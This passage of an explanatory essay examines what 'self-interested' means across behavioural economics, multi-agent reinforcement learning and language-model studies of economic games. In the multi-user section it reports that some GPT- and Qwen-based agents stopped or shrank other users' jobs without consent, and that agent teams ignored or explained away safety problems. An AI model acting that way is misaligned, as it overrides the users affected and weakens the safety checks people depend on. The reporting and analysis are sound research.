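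A high offer in the ultimatum game need not be generous, because responders often reject low offers and a selfish proposer will want to avoid rejection. Rejections are more informative, because a responder who turns down 2 pounds out of 10 gives up 2 pounds to deprive the proposer of 8. She cares about something besides money, but she isn't being kind.

A team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and found none that behaved as though everyone cared only about money. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected a low offer. Some players in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. The researchers connected these rejections with local customs that put a person who accepts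 a large gift in the giver's debt.

In the *public goods game*, several players decide how much to put into a common fund. Suppose four people have 10 pounds each, and every pound in the fund pays 50 pence to each of them. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 20 pounds. But a player gets back only half of what she herself puts in, so a player interested only in money contributes nothing, and four such players stay at 10 pounds each. In John Ledyard's 1995 survey of these experiments, people typically contributed 40% to 60% of their money at first and less as they repeated the game. Fehr and Schmidt report that cooperation stays stable if players can pay to punish those who don't contribute. A player who cared only about money would never do so in the last round.

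Most of the players are students who volunteer, and they might be kinder than other students. *Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences* reports, however, that students with stronger prosocial inclinations, as measured by an unrelated donation, were no more likely to take part in experiments.

### Whether generous people are consistent

Andreoni and Miller tested whether people who don't maximize their own money still maximize some utility function. In their first paragraph, they ask whether unselfish behaviour is "indeed self-interested", by which they mean only that a consistent ranking could have produced it. This wording reflects the common confusion of self-interest with utility maximization, though their experiment separates the two more clearly than any other.

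Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens with an anonymous partner. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last of the five sessions, and the tokens' value varied across decisions. In one decision, a student divided 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. In another, they were worth 2 points if kept and 1 if passed on. Each point paid 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one decision picked at random.

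Giving her partner a point therefore cost the student half a point in the first of these decisions and 2 points in the second. Students with 40 tokens passed on 3.4 of them on average when giving a point cost 4 points, and 14.8 when it cost a quarter of a point. Reviewing the experiment in *Giving according to GARP*, Eckel (2021) concludes that giving responds to price and income much as purchases do.

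The test of consistency was the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, which extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. Suppose a student has 60 tokens to divide with a partner. When each token is worth 2 points to her and 1 to her partner, she gives away 50, so she gets 20 points and her partner gets 50. When the values are reversed, she gives away only 10, so she gets 50 points and her partner gets 20. In each decision, she could have produced the result she chose in the other with 45 tokens and used the remaining 15 to make both of them better off. Her choices violate GARP, so no utility function that rises with both people's money fits them.

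Of the 176 students, 18 violated at least one of the axioms. For 14 of them, a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation. Only 3 had serious violations, so more than 98% of the students chose as if they were maximizing a utility function. When Andreoni and Miller simulated students who chose at random, 78% of them violated the axioms over eight decisions and 95% over eleven, so the test could detect inconsistent choices. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people chose among eight goods, including Coca-Cola and video games, and 95% of them violated GARP.

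Three utility functions exactly described the choices of 43% of the students. Selfish students maximized their own points. Equalizers maximized the smaller of the two payoffs, so they always split the points equally. Total-maximizers maximized the sum of the two payoffs, like a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who puts a weight of 1 on the other's money. Andreoni and Miller assigned each remaining student to the closest type.

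| Type | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit | Points for self and partner when giving is cheap | Points for self and partner when giving is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23% | 47% | 60 and 0 | 120 and 0 |
| Equalizer | 14% | 30% | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| Total-maximizer | 6% | 22% | 0 and 120 | 120 and 0 |

All three types maximize a utility function, but only the first is selfish. People who maximize the total payoff behave like selfish people when giving is expensive, so an experimenter has to vary the price of giving to distinguish the two types.

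Andreoni and Miller also tested their utility functions on new situations, as Binmore asks. They predicted a cooperation rate of 6% to 22% in a Prisoner's Dilemma they had run earlier, with 200 rounds and changing partners, and the actual rate was 20%. Their predictions for public goods games roughly matched average and first-round contributions but were too high for the last round. Binmore cites this decline in contributions with experience as evidence against such functions.

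Some students were spiteful. In the last session, 34 students saw fixed divisions of tokens and chose how much each token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. One division gave the student 10 tokens and her partner 130, so she could take 1 dollar while her partner got 13 dollars, or reduce both amounts. Eight of the students reduced the payments at least once, usually when their partner was ahead, although this cost them money too.

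### Disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a utility function that covers both the generous dictator and the responder who rejects a low offer. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player with both weights at 0 cares only about her own money.

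Suppose a proposer offers 2 pounds out of 10, and the responder's α is 0.5. If she accepts, she is 6 pounds behind, and her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is 0, so she does better by rejecting. If he offers 3 pounds, her utility from accepting is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she accepts. Her threshold is 2.50 pounds. In general, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is always less than half.

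Each pound the proposer adds to his offer leaves him 1 pound poorer but narrows his lead over the responder by 2 pounds. He therefore wants an equal split only if β, the utility he loses per pound of lead, is more than 0.5. Otherwise he offers just enough for the responder to accept.

The formula implies that, in a dictator game, a player with β above 0.5 gives half and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. Many dictators give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that some people's dislike of being ahead may not be linear. Andreoni and Miller's total-maximizers don't fit the formula at all. If one of them passes on all 60 tokens, she gets 0 points and her partner gets 120. The formula assigns that outcome a utility of −120α, compared with 40 for an equal split.

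Fehr and Schmidt also used the formula to explain why people who share in ultimatum games seem greedy in markets. In an experiment in four countries, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting almost everything. According to the formula, people who dislike inequality will bid as selfish people do. A proposer who refuses to bid high can't make the outcome equal, because someone else will make the deal, so he would rather win. The prices in such a market are therefore not evidence that the traders are selfish.

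### People who would rather not be asked

A student who splits the points equally may want her partner to have half, or she may only want to avoid seeming mean. Experimenters have tried to distinguish these motives by letting people avoid the decision. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators choose between playing a dictator game with 10 dollars and leaving with 9. If they left, the other person would never hear about the game. About a third took the 9 dollars.

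A greedy dictator could have played and kept all 10 dollars, and a generous one could have kept 9 and given 1 away, so neither greed nor generosity explains the choice to leave. That choice doesn't fit any utility function that depends only on the two payoffs and rises with the dictator's own. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, therefore let utility also depend on whether the person is in a situation where she can share. They distinguish between *willing sharers*, who seek out the chance to give, *reluctant sharers*, who give if they are in the game but would rather avoid it, and people who never share.

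In one dictator game experiment, letting people leave without losing money halved the number who shared, and some of the most generous dictators were among those who left. Paying people extra to play attracted mainly those who shared least. When playing cost money, few people entered, but those who did shared substantially.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let people avoid responsibility by not learning how their choice affected someone else. Some participants, called dictators, chose between 6 dollars for themselves with 1 for the other person, and 5 dollars each. When they could see these payoffs, 74% chose 5 each. In a second version, a coin flip had decided whether the other person's payoffs stayed the same or were swapped, in which case taking 6 dollars was best for both. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost, but only 56% did.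 When the payoffs were the same as in the first version, 37% chose 5 each.

If these dictators had valued the other person's money at a fixed weight *w*, about 74% should have clicked to see the payoffs, matching the share who chose 5 dollars each when the payoffs were visible. Choosing 5 each over 6 for themselves and 1 for the other person requires a weight above 1/4. A dictator who doesn't look does best to take the 6 dollars, which is worth 6 + 3*w* because the other person gets 3 dollars on average. Looking first and then choosing the better option is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average, which is higher exactly when *w* is above 1/4.

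Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people were just avoiding the effort of a click. They made dictators open one of two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. One folder revealed the payoffs, and 53% of the dictators chose the folder that didn't. The sample was only 54 students, half of them recipients.

Larger samples support the finding that many people avoid learning how their choices affect others. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined data on 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided this information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant across 14 studies, with rates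 in individual studies ranging from 16% to 73%. The rate falls sharply when the payoffs are shown unless people choose to hide them. Some people may also stay ignorant because they aren't paying attention, in which case their ignorance isn't evidence about their motives.

### Sympathy, commitment or neither

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. On that reading, a reluctant sharer serves her own welfare even when she gives. Suppose she has 10 dollars, and keeping it all would cause her shame that she would pay 3 dollars to avoid. Keeping everything is then worth 7 dollars to her. Giving 2 dollars away is worth 8 and leaving with 9 dollars is worth 9, because neither causes her shame. She therefore leaves if she has that option, and otherwise gives. Her motive is neither sympathy nor commitment in Sen's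 sense, because she is not troubled by the other person's fate.

But the same choices could come from commitment. Suppose she would feel no shame, but thinks that a person in a position to share ought to. In the game she gives 2 dollars, although she would be better off keeping them. She still prefers to leave with 9 dollars, because then she has no duty to share. This is a narrow sort of commitment, since she is happy to escape it, but it meets Sen's definition.

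Sympathy with the other person's poverty can't explain leaving, because the person who leaves knows that the other will get nothing. Sympathy with the other's feelings might, since he can't be disappointed if he never hears of the game. It is also consistent with some people's choice not to click the button. If they are moved by the discomfort of knowing that they have hurt someone, they can avoid it by not finding out, as Lincoln might have done by riding on. Someone committed to a fair result would have clicked, since clicking was free.

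Some people also avoid learning the payoffs so that they will not be tempted to abandon a generous choice. Grossman and Hua mention two studies that found this, but the behaviour is rare, and small changes in the set-up often remove it.

The best evidence that some people want to give comes from those who paid to enter Lazear and colleagues' sharing game. They could have kept more money by staying out, and nobody would have asked them for anything. They may have cared about the other person or enjoyed being generous. As with the woman who returned the wallet, we can't tell which from their choices alone.

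## What "self-interested agent" means in game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning

Experimenters have to work out from people's choices whether those people are selfish, whereas computer scientists often state at the outset that their artificial agents are "self-interested". They use the term for any agent with its own utility function, for agents that work for different people, and for agents that learn from separate rewards. An agent can fit any of these descriptions without being selfish.

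### The textbook definition

Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook for computer scientists, describe game theory as the study of interaction among "independent, self-interested agents". They explain that such agents need not want to harm each other or "care only about themselves". Each agent has its own description of which states of the world it likes, which can include good things happening to other agents, and it acts to bring those states about. By this definition, anyone who maximizes a utility function is self-interested, including the woman who would rather a stranger had the 10 pounds.

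Their example is Alice, who can go to a club, go to a film or watch a video at home. Alone, she gets a utility of 100 from the club and 50 from either of the others. But she may run into her enemy Bob, who lowers her utility by 90 at the club and 40 at the cinema, or her friend Carol, who multiplies the utility of either outing by 1.5. Bob is at the club 60% of the time and Carol 25%, and each is otherwise at the cinema.

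If Alice meets only Bob at the club, her utility is 100 − 90 = 10. If Carol is there too, it is 15. With Carol alone it is 150, and with neither of them it is 100. Weighting these utilities by their probabilities gives the club an expected utility of 51.75. The film gives 46.75 and staying at home gives 50, so Alice goes to the club.

Alice's utility depends on other people because Carol makes her evening more fun and Bob spoils it. This doesn't show that she cares what happens to them. Suppose instead that Carol is lonely, and that Alice adds 20, on top of her own enjoyment, to any outcome in which she keeps Carol company. The club is then worth 51.75 + 0.25 × 20 = 56.75, and the film 46.75 + 0.75 × 20 = 61.75. Alice goes to the film, although she expects to enjoy it less than the club or even an evening at home. She is self-interested in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's sense in both versions,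 but only in the original is she just pursuing her own enjoyment.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown don't always keep to their definition. They interpret utility numbers as an agent's "level of happiness", which brings back the older meaning of utility, and they call their chapter on coalitions "Teams of Selfish Agents". Game theorists add to the confusion by calling the main branch of their subject "noncooperative". As Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out, the word means only that the theory models individuals instead of groups. The theory also covers games in which the players have no conflict, such as two drivers who need to choose the same side of the road.

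### Agents with different owners

Engineers often use "self-interested" in a narrower sense, for agents that belong to different people, because they can't count on those agents to cooperate. A team that builds all the agents in a system can give them a single problem to solve and program them to cooperate. When the agents have different owners, nobody can program all of them, and each may have a different goal.

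Shoham and Leyton-Brown begin their book with a program of this kind, which shops online for you. It needs to reflect your preferences and budget, and it may have to bid against programs that represent other buyers. You are its *principal*, the person it acts for. Like Wicksteed's trustees, it bargains hard for somebody else. If it bids on a lamp, it has no use for the lamp itself, and it bids the same way whether you plan to keep the lamp or give it to a school.

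Their first example of a game also involves software that serves different people. Two colleagues share a network, and each can use either software that slows down when the network is congested or defective software that doesn't. If both use the software that slows down, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both use the defective software, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one uses the defective software, that person has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. Each colleague has a shorter delay with the defective software, whatever the other does, but both have longer delays when both use it than when neither does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

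Shoham and Leyton-Brown conclude that any rational user will choose the defective software. As in Ann and Bob's game, this holds only if the users care little enough about each other. Here, each must give the other's delay a weight of less than 1/3, which the textbook's definition of self-interest does not require.

### Learning from separate rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely in future if it led to more reward than expected. The researcher decides which events produce rewards and how large those rewards are.

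In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn in the same environment. Each usually has its own reward, and training pushes it to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards that this agent receives at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. When researchers call these agents self-interested or selfish, they usually mean that the sum contains only the agent's own points and nothing for the team.

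In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used self-interested agents to study games they called *sequential social dilemmas*. Cooperating in these games is a way of behaving that agents must learn over many steps, rather than a single choice as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce.

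*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) defines a sequential social dilemma as a game in which agents who each do what is best for themselves all end up with less than they could get by cooperating, although a single defector could exploit the cooperators. One of its examples is Clean Up, a game that Edward Hughes and colleagues used in research on cooperation. Each agent earns 1 point for every apple it eats. Waste builds up in a river, and apples stop growing when the river fills with it, but agents earn no points for cleaning the river.

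### Selfish and prosocial rewards

Researchers can make these agents cooperate by changing their rewards. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer gave each agent a share of the others' rewards. With two agents, the new reward is

u = c · r + (1 − c) · s

where r is the agent's original reward and s is the other agent's. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the weight c the "selfishness coefficient". An agent whose coefficient is 1 is "completely selfish", and one whose coefficient is 0 is "completely selfless".

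Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that sharing rewards makes agents more likely to settle on the better result in a *stag hunt*. Suppose two hunters get 4 points each if they both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Either can catch a hare without help, which is worth 3 points. If p is the probability that the other hunter goes after the stag, a selfish hunter does better with the stag only when 4p is more than 3, which means p is above 3/4.

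If c is ½, hunting the stag gives 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and hunting the hare gives 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so the stag is better whenever p is above 3/8. If agents choose at random at first, p starts at about ½, so a pair with shared rewards will tend to learn to hunt stags, while a selfish pair will tend to learn to hunt hares.

Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula for people who dislike inequality. The reward at any one step shows little about who is ahead, so they kept a running total for each agent in which older rewards gradually count for less. If e is the agent's own total and f is the other agent's, the reward becomes

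u = r − α · max(f − e, 0) − β · max(e − f, 0)

where α and β are again the penalties for being behind and for being ahead. With more than two agents, the formula averages the gaps.

Kevin McKee and colleagues borrowed *social value orientation* from psychology, which describes how someone divides rewards as an angle. If the others get nothing the angle is 0°, and if they get as much on average as the agent does it is 45°. In general, the angle θ is arctan(s/r), where s is the others' average reward. McKee's agents have a target angle θ* and lose reward when they miss it:

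u = r − w · |θ* − θ|

Wei and colleagues combined concern for others with concern for equality in the utility function u = (c · r^ρ + (1 − c) · s^ρ)^(1/ρ). When ρ is 1, u is Peysakhovich and Lerer's weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, u approaches the smaller of the rewards r and s, which Andreoni and Miller's equalizers maximized.

To compare the first three formulas with an ordinary reward, suppose an agent in Clean Up can either keep eating, which gives it 6 points and its partner none, or do its share of the cleaning, which gives each of them 4. For simplicity, assume they receive all their points at once, at the end.

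| Reward function | Keep eating (6 and 0) | Share the work (4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 6 | 4 |
| Shared reward, c = ½ | 3 | 4 |
| Inequity aversion, β = 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Social value orientation, target 45°, w = 0.1 per degree | 1.5 | 4 |

Only the agent in the top row does best by eating. The four agents could have identical neural networks and learning algorithms, and training pushes each towards the larger number in its own row. The prosocial agents maximize their own reward just as the selfish one does, and so does Wei and colleagues' "completely selfless" agent. The prosocial agents behave differently from the selfish one because researchers have made other agents' points part of their reward.

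### What the agents learned

Mohamed and colleagues compared several of these reward functions in Clean Up. They trained groups of five agents for 5 million steps and repeated the training eight times for each kind of agent. The agents all used the same basic learning algorithm and shared no parameters.

In the real world, an agent usually can't see how much reward another receives. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also tested agents that learned to predict their own rewards and used these predictions to judge how well the others were doing and would soon do. The table gives the average number of apples in 1,000 steps.

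| What each agent's reward depends on | Apples eaten by the group | Apples eaten by the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 248 | 5 |
| Own apples and the others' rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Own apples, with a penalty for inequality in actual rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Own apples, with a penalty for inequality in estimated present and future rewards | 1,353 | 252 |

Adding the other agents' rewards to each agent's own made the groups six times as productive, but the agents split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A penalty for inequality divided the work more evenly when it took account of what the other agents would soon earn, because an agent that had just cleaned the river no longer looked far behind. In those groups, each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

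Inequity aversion can also be destructive. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave others uneaten nearby, and an agent can give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 from its target. Groups of seven ordinary agents earned 211 points. Groups whose agents were penalized for inequality in actual rewards averaged −1,935, though the results varied enormously between runs. Some of these agents almost stopped eating, and some fired at each other. An agent that loses reward by being behind can gain by lowering the others' rewards, like Andreoni and Miller's spiteful students.

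One of Mohamed and colleagues' methods keeps each agent's reward the same but changes the learning rule, so that how well the other agents do also affects which of its actions become more likely. They note that this rule does not correspond to any fixed objective that the agent maximizes. Groups that learned this way ate 1,286 apples, and their poorest agent ate 83. These agents cooperate, but not because they maximize their own reward.

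### Why reward is not welfare

An apple in Clean Up is worth 1 point because a researcher chose that number, though Mohamed and colleagues describe a reward as an agent's "private signal of how good an experience was". In another of their experiments, two of the five agents got 2 points for each apple. They ate about as many apples as the others and finished with about twice as many points, but that seems a poor reason to think their lives went twice as well.

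Suppose a researcher subtracted 1 from every agent's reward at every step. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that used to earn 300 points would now earn −700. The change would not affect which behaviour was best, for the same reason that adding a constant to a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If rewards measured welfare, however, the change would make every agent much worse off.

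The poorest agent in the groups with shared rewards raises a similar difficulty. It ate no apples, but its training reward was high because it included the apples that the others ate. Neither its apple count nor its reward shows how well its life went, or whether it had a life that could go well.

Researchers disagree about whether even the most advanced models have welfare. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, call the question "uncertain and contested". They tested whether five language models treated other models as though those models could be helped or harmed, for example by supporting one that expressed distress. The models often did, but Cassel and colleagues caution that concern for the other model may not have caused this behaviour. An agent that has no welfare can't be self-interested in the ordinary sense, however much reward it collects.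 Whether training could produce a system that seeks reward for its own sake is a separate question.

### Loyalty to one user

Developers usually build language-model assistants to serve what Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call "one dominant user" in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. Such an assistant can harm a group without pursuing any interest of its own. Suppose Ann and Bob share a computing budget that covers ten jobs, and each has ten jobs to run. Ann's are worth 3 points each and Bob's are worth 1. One agent working for both would run all of Ann's jobs, for a total of 30 points. If they have separate agents and each claims half the budget, the total is 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20. The group loses 10 points, although neither agent gains anything for itself.

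Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested arrangements like these with five recent language models in 77 scenarios. They compared a single coordinator agent that served every user with teams in which each agent served one user. The agents had no built-in shared goal, which makes them self-interested in the engineers' sense. The scenarios involved a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of changes to shared software. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

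In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 simulated researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight. The jobs differed in importance, and the budget could not cover them all. Paliskara and colleagues scored each arrangement by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible total. The models tested included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
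|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, unable to send messages | 7% | 2% |

Loyalty to separate users explains only part of these losses, and the losses do not show that the agents were selfish. When teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and an agent that does nothing is not defending its user's interests. Teams also spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished.

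Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen looked the most ruthless. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

In the clinic scenarios, each agent acted for one patient. To get an urgent patient seen on time at a fully booked clinic, the agent had to reschedule someone else's routine appointment. Agents often failed their own patients by offering a later date or a place on a waiting list instead. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. The success rate for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

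The group orders often failed because agents didn't read their messages in time. For example, one user might ask for only a side dish, and another user's agent would place the order before seeing the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders without changing anything, 45.5% succeeded. When they gave agents the same goals but blocked them from ordering until they had read their messages, 73.1% succeeded.

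Groups can also do badly when their agents work on a single project. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that teams of agents writing software and consulting proposals often behaved less safely than a single agent. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less often for problems with the whole system and were more likely to ignore or explain away problems that arose. Appointing one agent as safety lead helped. So a bad result for a group is weak evidence that its members are self-interested, even in the engineers' sense.

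### The case for keeping the term

Specialists have some good reasons to keep using the term "self-interested". Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain what they mean by it, and it is useful to anyone who designs a system for other people's agents. Suppose an auction works only if every bidder truthfully reports what the item is worth to her. If a program can get the item for less by misreporting that value, the auction may fail, whoever benefits from the saving. Calling the agents "self-interested" is a brief way to warn designers not to rely on goodwill.

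The term also distinguishes agents with separate rewards from agents that share a team reward. For ordinary agents in Clean Up, even "selfish" fairly describes the reward function, since it gives no weight to anyone else's apples. Calling these agents selfish also leads people to expect, correctly, that they will rarely clean the river.

These reasons support having a term more than they support choosing "self-interested." "Agents with separate objectives" would give the auction's designer the same warning without suggesting that the agents look after themselves. It is longer, though, and "self-interested" is probably too well established to disappear. Readers can usually tell what it means from what the payoffs or rewards depend on and whom the agents work for.

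## Whether language models that defect in economic games are selfish

Researchers have begun to give language models the games that economists run with people, and some models cooperate much less than others. The models read a description of a game and reply with a choice. Nobody pays them, and unlike the agents in Clean Up, they don't learn from the points either. Still, reporters and some researchers have described the models that defect as selfish.

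### Reasoning and cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In its public goods game, each of four players either kept its 100 points or contributed all of them, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and split them evenly among the players. OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and its reasoning model o1 contributed in 20.

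Li and Shirado also ran a dictator game with 100 points and a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who then receives 200. Each model played each game 100 times.

| Model | Average share given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95 | 96 |
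| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32.1% | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version gave less in every pair. The gap was small for Claude outside the dictator game, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without reasoning. Li and Shirado also lowered GPT-4o's cooperation by making it write out 15 steps of reasoning before answering, after which it contributed in only 33% of trials.

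The prompts describe the points as the model's own gains. The dictator game prompt includes "You will earn the remaining points", and the public goods game prompt gives the model the option to "Keep the 100 points for yourself". The prompts give the model no goal, and they describe preferable strategies, trust and future interaction as uncertain.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could join a group whose members rewarded and punished each other. The prompts didn't give the models a goal either. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed more at its high reasoning setting (12.6 tokens) than at its low one (9.3), so extra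 reasoning didn't always reduce contributions.

The news site Digital Trends reported Li and Shirado's results under the headline *Your friendly neighbourhood AI just got smart and surprisingly selfish*. Pal, who wrote the article, said that "the 'smarter' we make AI, the more selfish it gets". Shirado was more careful, telling the Pittsburgh news outlet TribLive that smarter AI is "not always smarter for all domains".

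### Newer models

Later results don't fit Pal's rule. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten games about cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

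Larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Anthropic's four largest models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, compared with about 40% for its two small Haiku models. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Affonso tested the nine frontier models only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, and only once per game and strategy, while the other 16 models also played each other. Cooperation can depend heavily on the opponent's behavior, as Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected.

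A high rate of cooperation isn't evidence of generosity. In a game that both players know will last ten rounds, a player interested only in its own points may cooperate for a while so that its opponent keeps cooperating, but it has no reason to do so in round 10. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, while Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

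*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, such as an arms race, each built on a simple game. It found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often the model chose the action that was best for everyone. In the stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

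### From defection to selfishness

We can conclude that a model is selfish because it defected only if we assume that it wanted the points for itself. A student who keeps 10 dollars in a dictator game can buy lunch with it, but a model that keeps 100 points can't do anything with them and is no better off.

The model may instead be giving what it takes to be the correct answer. Textbooks teach that defecting is the rational choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a student who writes "defect" in an exam isn't being selfish. Some of the models' written reasoning reads like an exam answer. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although nobody had told it to pursue its own interest. A summary of *Corrupted by Reasoning* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, includes this line from a reasoning model: "the optimal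 strategy to maximize personal gain is to free-ride." A selfish player could reason the same way, so such lines don't show whether the model is selfish.

Cobben and colleagues have better evidence for the exam reading. When they added numerical payoffs to their stories about the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the models chose the game-theoretic solution 7.7 percentage points more often, and the action that was best for everyone 10.6 points less often. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models gave the textbook answer about 91% of the time. Cobben and colleagues think that seeing the payoffs prompts more self-interested reasoning. But the stories had already described which outcomes each side preferred, so a model that cared only about its own side's gains had little reason to change its answer unless the numbers made the question look like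 a game theory problem. Several models hardly changed, however, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

A model that defects may also be trying to do what its user wants. Cobben and colleagues wrote their stories in the first person. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival country makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. Grok's answer may be bad advice, but any gain would go to the minister's country. An adviser, like Wicksteed's trustee, can bargain hard for someone else without wanting anything for itself.

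### Looking for a utility function

Even if the points are worth nothing to a model, we can ask whether its choices fit a utility function, as Andreoni and Miller did with students. The simplest such function is the model's own points plus *w* times the other player's points.

In the dictator game, the giver loses one point for each point the other player gains. A player with *w* below 1 should therefore give nothing, and one with *w* above 1 should give everything. In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 100 points and the other player gains 200, so a player with *w* above ½ should cooperate whatever it expects the other to do. Any weight high enough to make a player give in the dictator game is therefore high enough to make it cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet o1 gave away 42% on average in the dictator game and cooperated in only 16 of 100 trials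 of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

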